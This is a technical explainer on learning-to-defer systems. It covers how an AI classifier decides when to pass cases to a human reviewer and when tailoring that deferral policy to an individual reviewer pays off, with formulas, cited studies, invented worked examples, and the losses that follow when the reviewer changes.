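# When to tailor an AI system's deferral policy to one human reviewer

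## Deferral policies and what tailoring one to a reviewer means

A deferral policy is the rule an AI system uses to choose whether to decide a case itself or pass it to a human reviewer. Organisations use these policies when cases arrive too fast for people to review them all. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes fraud detection for online shops, where a model handles most of the thousands of purchases a day and human analysts see a small share, perhaps 5%. A tool that sorts X-rays for a radiologist, or posts for a content moderator, makes the same choice.

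Reviewers differ in what they get right. One radiologist misses small fractures that a colleague catches, and one moderator understands slang that another misreads. An operator can ignore these differences when building the deferral policy, or can tailor it to one person's strengths and weaknesses. Tailoring can raise accuracy for as long as that person is the reviewer, but reviewers change after deployment, and tailoring requires collecting data.

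### The deferral rule

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives a medical example. A model screens patients for melanoma and defers some cases to a doctor, who runs further tests and decides. The model is poor at recognising non-pigmented melanoma, so it defers any case that might be one. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that type, deferring makes a wrong diagnosis more likely, and the model should answer despite its uncertainty. With a doctor who knows the type well, the model should defer more of these cases, including some where it is fairly confident.

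Such a system has two parts. The classifier, written $h$, takes the features $x$ of a case (an image, the text of a post) and returns an answer. The rejector, $r$, takes the same features and returns 0 if the classifier's answer stands or 1 if the reviewer decides. Write $y$ for the true answer and $m$ for the reviewer's answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, count one error whenever the party that decided the case was wrong:

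$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]\;+\;\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\,\big]$$

System accuracy is $1-L$, the share of all cases decided correctly, whether by the AI or the reviewer. Coverage is the share of cases the AI decides itself, those with $r(x)=0$. Accuracy should be read alongside coverage, because a system can reach high accuracy by sending nearly every case to a good reviewer.

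Each case contributes its own term to the expected error, so the best policy minimises it one case at a time. If the AI decides, its best answer is the most probable one, and the chance that this answer is right is $\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$. If the reviewer decides, the chance of a right answer is $P(m=y\mid x)$. The optimal rejector therefore defers exactly when

$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x).$$

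When several reviewers are free, the natural extension is to compare the AI with the reviewer most likely to be right on this case (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*). If each consultation also carries a penalty $c$, measured in units of error, the optimal system defers only when the reviewer's accuracy exceeds the classifier's by at least $c$ (*When More Experts Hurt*, 2026).

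Both probabilities in the rule are conditional on the case, and the rule doesn't use the reviewer's overall accuracy. A reviewer who is worse than the AI on average may therefore still be the better choice for some cases. Madras and colleagues tested this in a simulation that used criminal-justice records to predict reoffending. Their simulated decision-maker had information that the model lacked, but they flipped 30% of the decision-maker's answers for younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The best deferring systems were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone, and they deferred more often on older defendants, for whom the decision-maker was reliable. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a radiologist who can read the patient's medical records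 while the AI sees only the X-ray. With that extra information, the radiologist can beat even the best classifier that anyone could train on the image.

### Four policies, by what they use about the reviewer

Only the left-hand side of the rule depends on the reviewer. To choose a deferral policy, the operator therefore decides whose chance of being right to use there and how to estimate it.

A confidence-only policy defers whenever the AI's confidence falls below a threshold, and it needs no data about reviewers. Madras and colleagues proved that this older approach, known as rejection learning, is the special case of learning to defer in which the reviewer does equally well on every case. Setting the threshold at 80% therefore assumes, usually without checking, that the reviewer is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of hybrid decision systems,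 suggests that this assumption is likely to fail on cases that are hard for the model, because they may be hard for the person as well.

An average-reviewer policy replaces the constant with the chance that a typical member of the reviewer pool gets the case right, which varies from case to case. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) defines this as each reviewer's chance of being right, averaged over the pool. The average captures what reviewers have in common. For instance, moderators should do better than a machine on satirical posts, where the meaning depends on context. Madras and colleagues expected such shared tendencies to help a lot, and suggested that developers could gather decisions from many people instead of from the particular reviewer.

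With an adaptive policy, the left-hand side becomes $P(m=y\mid x,e)$, where $e$ represents the reviewer on duty. One trained policy covers all reviewers and takes a description of the current one as a second input. Tailor and colleagues derive this description from a context set, a small set of cases with known answers that the reviewer has judged, such as a few warm-up diagnoses before a shift. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, use the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong decisions, so the estimated probability can fall as a radiologist tires and recover after a break.

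A reviewer-specific policy uses the same quantity for one named person, estimated in advance from many of that person's decisions. In principle, the adaptive policy estimates the same number, but from far less evidence. The reviewer-specific estimate does not change when someone else takes over the reviewing.

A calculation with invented figures shows how the four differ. Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 lesions are pigmented and 200 are not. The AI is right on 95% of the pigmented lesions and 70% of the others, and its stated confidence matches those rates. Both doctors are right on 90% of the pigmented lesions, but on the others Doctor A is right on 60% and Doctor B on 85%. They split the shifts equally. No policy defers a pigmented lesion, so the policies can differ only on the other 200.

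| Policy | Reviewer's chance assumed on a non-pigmented lesion | System accuracy (coverage), A on duty | System accuracy (coverage), B on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-only, 80% threshold | 80%, for anyone | 88% (80%) | 93% (80%) |
| Average-reviewer | 72.5%, for anyone | 88% (80%) | 93% (80%) |
| Adaptive, if its estimates are good | about 60% for A, about 85% for B | 90% (100%) | 93% (80%) |
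| Reviewer-specific, one policy per doctor | 60% for A, 85% for B | 90% (100%) | 93% (80%) |

Tailoring doesn't improve accuracy on Doctor B's shifts, because the cruder policies already send B the right cases. It raises accuracy on A's shifts by two points, all from cases the AI no longer defers to A. If A worked three shifts in four, the pool average would drop to about 66%, below the AI's 70%. The average-reviewer policy would then stop deferring, and accuracy on B's shifts would fall from 93% to 90%. Information about a reviewer changes an outcome only on cases where the AI's chance of being right lies between that reviewer's and the stand-in's. Even large differences between reviewers don't matter on cases where the AI is more accurate than all of them or less accurate than all of them.

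Tailor and colleagues produced the same effect with trained models. They simulated three reviewers who were right on 1%, 80% and 95% of cases, and included one cluster of data with two evenly mixed labels, where the classifier could do no better than chance. The average-reviewer policy used the same deferral boundary for everyone, so it passed too many cases to the worst reviewer and too few to the best. The adaptive policy passed nothing to the worst reviewer and the whole mixed cluster to the best. The 1% reviewer is artificial and exaggerates the adaptive policy's advantage, but a policy built for the average reviewer will generally defer too often to weak reviewers and too rarely to strong ones.

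### How a system learns the rule

Training has to estimate the two probabilities from examples because nobody observes them directly. Learning to defer uses triples $(x, y, m)$ of a case, its true label and the reviewer's answer, whereas ordinary classifier training uses only the case and its label.

The count of errors $L$ jumps between whole values and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow, so researchers minimise a smoother substitute, a surrogate loss. Madras and colleagues, who introduced learning to defer, trained a model to output both a prediction and a probability of deferring, and minimised the expected loss of the whole system. Mozannar and Sontag then showed that a multi-class version of that loss could settle on the wrong rule even with unlimited data. In their test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it learned never to defer. Their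 replacement became the starting point for most later work. A single network produces $K+1$ scores, one for each of the $K$ possible answers and one, $g_\perp$, for deferring, and training minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{g_y(x)}}{Z(x)}\;-\;\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log\frac{e^{g_\perp(x)}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=e^{g_\perp(x)}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{g_k(x)}.$$

The first term raises the score of the true answer. The second raises the deferral score, $g_\perp$, but only on cases the reviewer got right. The trained system defers when $g_\perp$ is at least as high as every other score.

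Minimizing this surrogate reproduces the optimal rule. Write $p$ for the reviewer's chance of being right on case $x$. At the minimum, answer $k$ receives the share $P(y=k\mid x)/(1+p)$ of the total and deferral receives $p/(1+p)$. The denominators are equal, so comparing the shares is the same as comparing the two sides of the rule. Statisticians call a surrogate with this property consistent, and *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) credits Mozannar and Sontag with the first convex consistent surrogate for this problem.

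The reviewer affects only the second term, and only through whether their answer was right. The formula therefore changes little from one policy to another. To train an average-reviewer policy, Tailor and colleagues replace the indicator $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ with the fraction of the pool that got the case right. For an adaptive policy, they keep the indicator and give $g_\perp$ the description of the reviewer as an extra input.

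The 2020 loss has a known defect that later work has fixed. Estimating the probability $p$ that the reviewer is right, for instance to compare two reviewers, requires computing it from the deferral share $s$ as $s/(1-s)$. An imperfectly trained network can return a share above one half, which makes the estimate greater than 1. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) traced the defect to the loss's symmetric treatment of answers and deferral, and fixed it with an asymmetric version. Montreuil and colleagues go further and give each reviewer a separate output that always lies between 0 and 1.

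### Two depths of tailoring

An operator who tailors a policy to a reviewer must decide whether to fit only the rejector or the classifier as well. Charusaie and colleagues call these options staged and joint learning. Staged learning trains the classifier on all available cases without accounting for the reviewer, freezes it, and then fits the rejector to the reviewer. Joint learning trains both parts together, so that the classifier can use its capacity on the cases that are unlikely to be deferred.

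The optimal classifier gives the most probable answer, whoever the reviewer is. A classifier that could reach that optimum would gain nothing from knowing the reviewer, so the deep option can help only when the classifier falls short. Mozannar and Sontag built an example in which the data contain two groups, the reviewer is perfect on the larger one, and the classifier can draw only a straight boundary. A classifier trained alone compromises between the groups and fits neither well, but one trained jointly with the deferral policy can leave the larger group to the reviewer and fit the smaller one well. Over 200 simulated versions of this set-up, joint training beat the staged approach by an average of 6.4 points of system accuracy (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1), but only when the researchers gave zero weight to fitting the true label on cases the reviewer got right. With a deep network on CIFAR-10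 and simulated reviewers, the average advantage was 1.0 point.

Theory also supports this. For tasks with two possible answers, Charusaie and colleagues bounded the worst-case loss from the staged approach, given the best choice of model families at a set level of complexity. The loss lies between $1/(d_h+1)$ and $d_r/d_h$, where $d_h$ and $d_r$ are the VC dimensions of the classifier and the rejector, a measure of their richness. With the best choice of families, a classifier 100 times as rich as the rejector therefore loses at most one percentage point. The result assumes perfect training at both stages, which no real system achieves, but it suggests that with large modern models most of the value of tailoring comes from the rejector.

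The available data can affect whether joint or staged training works better. With only 2,000 training images, all with a reviewer's answer, Mozannar and Sontag reached 70.1% system accuracy using one jointly trained network, compared with 62.3% for separately trained parts. One network makes better use of few examples than two. More often, an operator has many labelled cases but the reviewer has judged only a few of them. Charusaie and colleagues argue that the staged approach can do better in that situation, because its classifier learns from all the labelled cases.

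Comparisons between the two depths should also account for coverage. On images with real crowd-worker labels, Mozannar and Sontag report 96.3% system accuracy for their joint method and 95.1% for the staged one. Coverage was 51.7% for the joint method and 79.5% for the staged one, so the joint method sent the reviewer more than twice as many cases, and some of its 1.2-point advantage may come from that extra human work. The "reviewer" in this test was a random draw from about fifty people's answers to each image, so the joint method's policy is an average-reviewer policy in the terms used here, regardless of how deeply it was fitted.

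Joint training has another drawback that accuracy figures don't show. Leitão and colleagues object that a jointly trained classifier is useless on the cases it has learned to defer. It cannot give the fraud analyst a provisional score on them, and if the analysts are away, it has to decide cases it never learned to handle. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) acknowledges the problem and adds a term to the loss that trains the classifier on every case, though this gives up some theoretical guarantees. Madras and colleagues had already mentioned a simpler measure, preventing the deferral decision from influencing the classifier's training. Freezing the classifier keeps everything specific to the reviewer in one replaceable part. After joint training, the classifier also has gaps on the cases left to that reviewer, so replacing the rejector alone will not adapt the system to someone else.

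## Measuring how much there is to gain

Tailoring can add only the gains that a policy fails to achieve without information about the individual reviewer. The first step in measuring its value is therefore to measure how well the untailored system performs.

### What deferral achieves without a named reviewer

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) measured the gain from dividing cases between doctors and a neural network in screening for diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the retina. Doctors grade photographs of the back of the eye on a five-point scale, and a patient at grade 3 or above needs a specialist. The researchers trained the network to make the same referral decision, then scored both it and the doctors against a verdict that several doctors had reached by discussing each image. The doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of images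 and the network on about 4%. Dividing the images between them cut the error to about 3.5%.

To divide the images, the researchers trained two more small networks, one to estimate the chance that the main network would be wrong on an image and the other to estimate the chance that a doctor would be. They ranked the images by the difference and gave the doctors those where the main network's estimated chance of error most exceeded the doctor's. The doctor here was a composite of everyone who had graded the images, so this is what this report calls an average-reviewer policy.

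Some of the improvement came from second opinions. The researchers held the total number of doctors' grades fixed, so each image the network handled freed a doctor to grade another. If the network took half the images, two doctors could grade each of the rest. The drop from 4% to 3.5% therefore reflects both better routing and extra human attention on hard cases. Ranking the images by the network's uncertainty, without estimating the doctors' errors, also beat both the doctors and the network alone, though by less.

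The doctors had the lower chance of error on only about 5% of the images. On a second collection, where half of the doctors' grades served as the true answer, the share was about 10%. The network made no mistakes on 44% of the images in the main collection, so a reviewer's particular skill cannot matter there. These error rates are from 2019 and are a poor guide to current systems, but they show how much a policy can achieve without information about which doctor is on duty. Tailoring can only help by reducing the errors that remain.

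### The gain formula

For a case $x$, let $a(x)$ be the AI's chance of being right and $p_e(x)$ be reviewer $e$'s chance. Let $\bar p(x)$ be the average of $p_e(x)$ over the pool, weighted by each reviewer's share of the work. We assume the rota doesn't depend on the case, so any reviewer may be on duty when it arrives.

A reviewer-specific policy with perfect information picks the better of the AI and the person on duty. Averaged over reviewers, its accuracy on the case is $\mathbb{E}_e[\max(a(x),p_e(x))]$. An average-reviewer policy has to make the same choice whoever is on duty. If it keeps the case, its accuracy is $a(x)$. If it defers, its accuracy averages $\bar p(x)$ over the rota. At its best it gets the larger of the two. Both expressions follow from the optimal rules that Tailor and colleagues derived for the two policies. The gain from tailoring is the difference, averaged over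 cases:

$$G=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[\max(a(x),p_e(x))\big]-\max\big(a(x),\bar p(x)\big)\Big]$$

$G$ is never negative. For every reviewer, $\max(a,p_e)$ is at least $a$ and at least $p_e$, so its average over reviewers is at least $a$ and at least $\bar p$.

A second form of the formula makes it clearer when the gain is zero. Let $U(x)$ be the average amount by which reviewers beat the AI on the case, counting zero for those who don't. Let $D(x)$ be the average amount by which the AI beats the reviewers, again counting zero for the others. The first term of the formula is then $a+U$. Since $\bar p=a+U-D$, the second term is $a+\max(0,\,U-D)$. Subtracting gives

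$$G(x)=\min\big(U(x),\,D(x)\big).$$

Tailoring gains something only when some reviewers are better than the AI and others are worse on the same kind of case. If the average-reviewer policy has the AI decide these cases, tailoring recovers $U$, the advantage of the strong reviewers over the AI. If the policy defers them, tailoring recovers $D$, the loss from deferring to weak reviewers. $U$ is zero when no reviewer is better than the AI, and $D$ is zero when none is worse.

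The two doctors in the melanoma calculation can serve as a check. On non-pigmented lesions, Doctor A was 10 points below the AI and Doctor B was 15 points above it, and they split the shifts equally, so $U$ is 7.5 points and $D$ is 5 points. The gain is 5 points on a fifth of the cases, or one point overall, which matches the earlier table averaged over both doctors' shifts.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the gain, which an operator can calculate before testing the AI. For a given set of reviewers, the gain is largest when the AI's accuracy equals the reviewers' average, and that maximum is half the average distance between each reviewer's accuracy and that average. For two reviewers with equal workloads, this is a quarter of the gap between them. If they differ by 20 points on a type that makes up 10% of cases, tailoring the policy for that type can raise system accuracy by at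 most half a point.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an AI handles 1,000 cases, of which 800 are routine, 100 are of a hard type, B1, and 100 are of another hard type, B2. Two reviewers, R1 and R2, share the work equally.

| Case type | Cases | AI | R1 | R2 | Average reviewer | $U$ (points) | $D$ (points) | Correct decisions gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 97% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 2 | 0 |
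| B1 | 100 | 85% | 95% | 70% | 82.5% | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| B2 | 100 | 85% | 70% | 95% | 82.5% | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |

The average reviewer is worse than the AI on all three types of case, so the average-reviewer policy leaves every case to the AI, which gets 946 of 1,000 right. When R1 is on duty, a tailored policy defers the B1 cases, and R1 gets 95 of them right instead of the AI's 85. When R2 is on duty, it defers the B2 cases, with the same improvement. Either way, the total rises by 10 to 956. This gain requires a person to review 100 cases that the AI would otherwise decide alone, or ten reviews per additional correct decision. The policy also has to match the reviewer on duty, because R2 is worse than the AI on the cases that R1's policy defers.

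R1 and R2 are both 92.5% accurate overall, which is lower than the AI's overall accuracy. A manager who compared only these totals would see no reason to tailor. Large overall differences can be just as misleading. If two reviewers scored 84% and 60% on both hard types, tailoring would still gain nothing, because neither beats the AI.

The size of the gain also depends on the policy it is compared with. Suppose the AI's stated confidence is accurate and a confidence-only policy defers everything below 90%. This policy sends both hard types to whoever is on duty and results in 941 correct decisions. Tailoring seems to gain 15 decisions over this policy, but five of them come from knowing that the average reviewer is weaker than the AI on these cases. The operator could gain those five using only the data needed to calculate the average.

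The gain is even larger if the system can choose between reviewers. With both R1 and R2 available, it could send B1 to R1 and B2 to R2 and get 966 right, which doubles the original gain. Many studies with several reviewers measure this larger gain. It is relevant to an operator who can assign cases to people, but it overstates the benefit when the only choice is between the AI and the one person on duty.

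### Simulated reviewers

Tailor and colleagues directly tested how the gain depends on the similarity between reviewers. They used a set of traffic signs in 43 classes, CIFAR-10, and HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in seven diagnostic classes. Each simulated reviewer was perfect on five classes for the traffic signs and on one class for each of the other two datasets. On all other classes, the reviewer gave the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise guessed at random. The researchers raised $p$ from 0.1, where the reviewers were specialists with little in common, to 0.95, where they were nearly interchangeable.

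They trained the policies on ten reviewers, replaced five of them with new ones for the test, and drew one reviewer at random for each test image. The adaptive policy received a context set of 50 images for each reviewer, or 140 for the skin lesion dataset. When the reviewers differed most, it reached higher system accuracy than the average-reviewer policy, and the reviewers were right more often on the cases it deferred to them. The gap narrowed on all three datasets as the reviewers became more alike.

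The formula explains why. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of some class and one reviewer in ten has mastered it. At $p=0.1$ the other nine are far below the AI, so $D$ is large and $U$ is a tenth of 20 points. The gain on that class is 2 points, even though the reviewers differ greatly, because only one in ten beats the AI. At $p=0.95$ all ten beat the AI and the gain is zero. As $p$ rises, the gain disappears first where the AI is least accurate, because ordinary reviewers overtake it soonest there. This fits the gradual narrowing that Tailor and colleagues observed. Their adaptive policy also had to estimate each reviewer's skill from the context set, so its measured advantage is the gain minus any loss from estimation errors.

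Other simulations build in much larger differences between reviewers. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) simulates ten reviewers who are always right on eight of ten classes and always wrong on the other two. All ten are about 80% accurate overall, so they differ only in which classes they get wrong. If eight of the ten reviewers are right on a given class and the AI is right on 80% of its cases, both $U$ and $D$ are 16 points. The possible gain is then eight times that of the specialists in the previous example.

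Ramgolam and colleagues explain that they chose these skill levels to make deferral worthwhile, because the system would rarely defer to weaker reviewers and nearly perfect ones would make the classifier redundant. They also deliberately used a small, fallible network as the classifier, which they describe as common practice in the field. Such experiments can show that a method finds differences between reviewers when they exist, but their results can't be used to predict the gain for a team of trained radiologists or moderators, none of whom is likely to be wrong every time on a fifth of the categories.

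### Real human answers

*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) tested individual modelling on real people's answers. Five annotators had each classified the scientific content of the same 1,000 passages from biomedical journals. They were right on 82%, 93%, 89%, 90% and 64% of the passages. The researchers chose this labelling task over others in the same data because the annotators varied more on it, so it is a favourable case for tailoring.

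The experiment compared two policies. One treated the five annotators as a single person and sent each deferred passage to one of them at random. The other modelled them individually and could choose who received the passage. Each test set had 300 passages, and the score was the number of correct decisions minus a penalty for each human decision. With a penalty of 0.1, ten human decisions lower the score by as much as one correct decision raises it.

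| Charge per human decision | Annotators treated as one | Annotators modelled individually | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 270.4 | +20.1 |
| 0.05 | 237.5 | 257.3 | +19.8 |
| 0.1 | 239.7 | 245.2 | +5.5 |
| 0.3 | 230.3 | 229.8 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 231.2 | 230.3 | −0.9 |

When human time was free, modelling the annotators individually raised accuracy from 83.4% to 90.1%. The first three differences were statistically significant and the last two were not. At the highest charges, the charge for a human answer exceeded its benefit, and both policies scored about the same as the AI alone, which scored 231.2. In the invented example, the 10 extra correct decisions require 100 reviews, so a charge of 0.1 per review also cancels the gain.

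Most of the 6.7-point improvement is possible without knowing who is good at which passages. The individual policy never used the fifth annotator, who was right only 64% of the time. Dropping that person and choosing at random among the other four would give an expected accuracy of 88.5%, or about 265 correct passages out of 300, which is roughly three-quarters of the improvement. Sending every passage to the second annotator would give about 279 correct, more than the individual policy achieved. An operator with free choice of reviewers and no limit on their time could therefore do better here by ranking reviewers on overall accuracy and sending every passage to the best one.

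The published accuracies also give a rough estimate of the gain when one annotator is on duty and the AI is the only alternative. The AI alone was right on 77.1% of passages. Four annotators were more accurate than that, and the fifth was 13 points less accurate. If each served a fifth of the time, and all passages were treated as one type, $U$ would be 9.1 points and $D$ 2.6 points. Tailoring would gain 2.6 points, less than half of the reported improvement, all from giving the weakest annotator's cases to the AI. A breakdown by kind of passage could change this estimate.

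Gao and colleagues also simulated three reviewers on two other datasets, one of scene images and one of texts, with a charge of 0.3. In one version, each reviewer was a model trained on a different random sample of the same data, which would tend to make them alike. Modelling them individually raised the score by only 0.5% and 0.9%. In the other version, the reviewers were right on 60%, 70% and 80% of cases, regardless of type, and the score rose by 4.2% and 9.3%. Only the 9.3% increase was statistically significant. The policy could improve on a random choice of these reviewers simply by preferring the most accurate one.

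More recent tests with human labels still leave the on-duty question open. Two from 2026 use CIFAR-10H, which contains crowd workers' labels for the CIFAR-10 test images. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) simulates three reviewers using three pooled groups of annotators, with added noise. The learned policy was more accurate than a baseline that used the classifier when its confidence was at least 50% and otherwise consulted a group at random. This baseline has no information about the reviewers, not even about the average reviewer, so the comparison has the same problem as the confidence-only comparison in the invented example. It also gives the learned policy credit for choosing between groups.

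Montreuil and colleagues kept the annotators separate. They drew 5, 10 or 20 at a time from those who had labelled at least 200 images, and filled in missing answers with a prediction based on how common each class was. With 20 annotators, one of the existing methods they tested deferred at least 99% of the images, so its system accuracy almost entirely reflects the annotators' accuracy. Neither test compares a policy tailored to one reviewer with a policy built for the average reviewer while that same reviewer is on duty, so an operator who wants to know the difference would need to measure it on their own cases.

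### Estimating the gain on an operator's own cases

The operator first divides cases into types, using only information the system has before anyone decides, such as the kind of scan, the language of a post, or the AI's provisional answer. The true answer can't define a type. If a doctor is much better on malignant lesions than on benign ones, the policy can use that difference only as far as the AI can tell the two apart. The operator can then discard any type on which the AI is almost always right, because $U$ can't exceed the AI's error rate. The types worth comparing are those where the AI's accuracy might fall between that of the best and worst reviewers.

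Types that are too broad can hide the gain. If the operator in the invented example merged B1 and B2, both reviewers would score 82.5% against the AI's 85%, and the measured gain would be zero. Tailor and colleagues simulated such hidden differences by grouping the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, another image collection, into 20 broader ones. Each reviewer was always right on just 12 of the original classes, while the AI and the reviewers had to name only the broad class. A policy that gave more weight to context images similar to the current case did better than one that weighted all of them equally.

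Merging types can also produce a false gain. Suppose that on one type the AI scores 95% and two reviewers score 90% and 80%, while on an equally common type the AI scores 55% and the reviewers score 80% and 60%. Tailoring gains nothing on either type, because the average-reviewer policy already keeps the first and defers the second. If the two types are merged, the AI's 75% falls between the reviewers' 85% and 70%, and the formula gives a gain of 2.5 points. An operator can avoid this by letting the average-reviewer policy use the same types as the tailored one.

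Next, every reviewer should judge the same sample of cases with known answers, without seeing the AI's answer. The sample has to include cases that the AI currently keeps, because records from normal operation contain only the cases that the existing policy deferred. In the invented example, that policy never defers B1 or B2, so the operator could not learn from those records that R1 is better than the AI on B1. The operator then uses the reviewers' scores to compute $U$ and $D$ for each type, multiplies the smaller of the two by the type's share of cases, and adds up the results.

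These estimates need a correction for chance, because small samples make reviewers look more different than they are. Suppose every reviewer in a large pool is right on 85% of B1 cases, as is the AI, so the true gain is zero. If each reviewer judges 20 cases, the standard error of a score is $\sqrt{0.85\times0.15/20}$, or 8 percentage points, and two reviewers' scores will differ by about 9 points on average. By chance, some will score above the AI and others below it, so $U$ and $D$ will both be about 3 points and the formula will give a gain of 3 points. If the same happens on B2, the false gain is about 6 correct decisions per 1,000, compared with a real gain of 10 in the example.

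The errors don't cancel, because $\max(a,p_e)$ keeps a lucky score but replaces an unlucky one with the AI's accuracy. In a large pool, the average reviewer's score is based on many more cases, so the second term of the formula hardly changes and the estimated gain is too high. With only two or three reviewers, the average is noisy too, so the estimate can be wrong in either direction.

Even a large dataset can have few labels per person. CIFAR-10H has 511,400 labels from 2,571 people, according to Gao and colleagues, which is about 200 per person, or 20 for each of the ten classes. Raghu and colleagues found a much larger improvement when they ranked images by the doctors' actual error rates instead of predicted ones, but chance probably also affected this result. They took the actual rates from the same pool of grades that they sampled to score the doctors, so the ranking could benefit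 from mistakes that other doctors might not repeat.

As a safeguard, the operator can use half of the cases to decide which types to defer to each reviewer and the other half to compare that policy with the average-reviewer policy. The measured gain can be negative, because a policy fitted to lucky scores will defer cases it should have kept. $G$ can't be negative, because it assumes that the true accuracies are known. The operator can also repeatedly shuffle the reviewers' names among the answers to each case and recompute the gain each time. The average over these shuffles shows how much gain would appear if the reviewers were interchangeable.

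Before fitting the policy, the operator can also move each reviewer's score towards the pool average. Write $\hat p_e$ for the reviewer's measured score on a type, $n$ for the number of cases behind it and $\tau^2$ for the true variance between reviewers. The adjusted score is

$$\tilde p_e=\bar p+w\,(\hat p_e-\bar p),\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}.$$

A rough estimate of $\tau^2$ is the observed variance between reviewers minus the variance expected from chance alone, $\bar p(1-\bar p)/n$. If reviewers' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 85%, a score based on 20 cases gets a weight of 0.28. The adjusted estimate for a reviewer who scored 95% is then about 88%. If the AI is right on 90% of that type of case, a policy using the raw score would defer these cases to the reviewer, while one using the adjusted score would leave them with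 the AI.

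## What goes wrong when the reviewer changes, and how soon it shows

A tailored policy improves accuracy only while it matches the person on duty. If that reviewer leaves or loses some skills, the policy still routes cases by the old skills. Tailor and colleagues note that it then sends the reviewer cases that the AI would handle better and leaves the AI with cases that the reviewer would handle better.

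### The loss formula

Suppose R2 replaces R1 without notice in the worked example, and the system keeps using R1's policy. That policy defers the 100 B1 cases. R1 would have got 95 of them right and the AI 85, but R2 gets only 70. Deferring these cases to R2 therefore causes 15 more errors per 1,000 cases than leaving them to the AI. R1's policy also leaves the 100 B2 cases to the AI, which gets 85 right, while R2 would have got 95.

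The mismatch loss, $\Lambda$, is the accuracy of the average-reviewer policy minus the accuracy of the mismatched policy, both measured with the new reviewer. In the example, the average-reviewer policy leaves every case to the AI and gets 946 right. R1's policy gets 931 right when R2 is the reviewer, so the loss is 15 cases, or 1.5 percentage points. The ten missed B2 cases don't add to the loss, because the average-reviewer policy misses them too.

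For the general formula, let $\bar d(x)$ be 1 if the average-reviewer policy defers case $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $d_o(x)$ be the same for the policy fitted to the old reviewer. Write $p_n(x)$ for the new reviewer's chance of being right and, as before, $a(x)$ for the AI's. A policy is right with probability $a(x)$ on a case it keeps and $p_n(x)$ on a case it defers. Subtracting one policy's accuracy from the other's gives

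$$\Lambda=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(\bar d(x)-d_o(x)\big)\,\big(p_n(x)-a(x)\big)\Big].$$

The old policy and the average-reviewer policy give different results only on cases where one defers and the other doesn't. When only the old policy defers, the loss from keeping it is the amount by which the AI outperforms the new reviewer. When only the average-reviewer policy defers, the loss is the amount by which the new reviewer outperforms the AI.

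Unlike the gain $G$, the loss $\Lambda$ can have either sign. If R1's replacement were right on 92% of B1 cases, R1's policy would still beat the average-reviewer policy by 7 cases per 1,000, and $\Lambda$ would be negative. The old reviewer's accuracy affects the loss only by determining which cases the old policy defers, so a small gain can come with a large loss. Comparing the two reviewers' overall accuracy would not reveal the loss either, since R1 and R2 are both right on 92.5% of cases.

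### Four kinds of change

The table compares the routing after each change with the best routing for whoever is on duty now.

| Change | Cases wrongly sent to the reviewer | Cases wrongly kept by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Another person takes over | Those on which the old reviewer beat the AI and the new one doesn't | Those on which the new reviewer beats the AI and the old one didn't |
| The same person tires or learns | Tiring: those on which their accuracy has fallen below the AI's | Learning: those on which their accuracy has risen above the AI's |
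| The pool's mix of skills shifts | Types on which the average reviewer has become weaker than the AI | Types on which the average reviewer has become stronger than the AI |
| No reviewer is available | None | All those on which the absent reviewer would have beaten the AI |

Tailor and colleagues give two everyday examples of a handover: a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital fills in during a staff shortage, or a new radiologist joins the team. The old and new reviewers can differ greatly in skill. Chen (2016), in *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, compared 59 new readers in UK breast screening with 726 experienced ones on the same difficult test cases. The new readers detected 72.35% of cancers on average, and the experienced readers 85.82%. If an AI detected 80% of these cancers, deferring to a typical experienced reader would catch more of them, but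 deferring to a typical new reader would catch fewer.

A handover is usually easy to detect because the rota or login identifies the reviewer, so the system can switch policies. The change goes unnoticed if colleagues share an account, or if the operator built one policy for "the radiologist" and never linked it to a name.

A reviewer's performance can change through fatigue or learning even when the same person stays on the rota. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. They also looked for drift in CIFAR-10H, a crowd-labelled image set for which each annotator judged 200 images in one session. On this easy task, only 18 of the 2,571 annotators became more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half, and nine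 of those had failed the attention checks.

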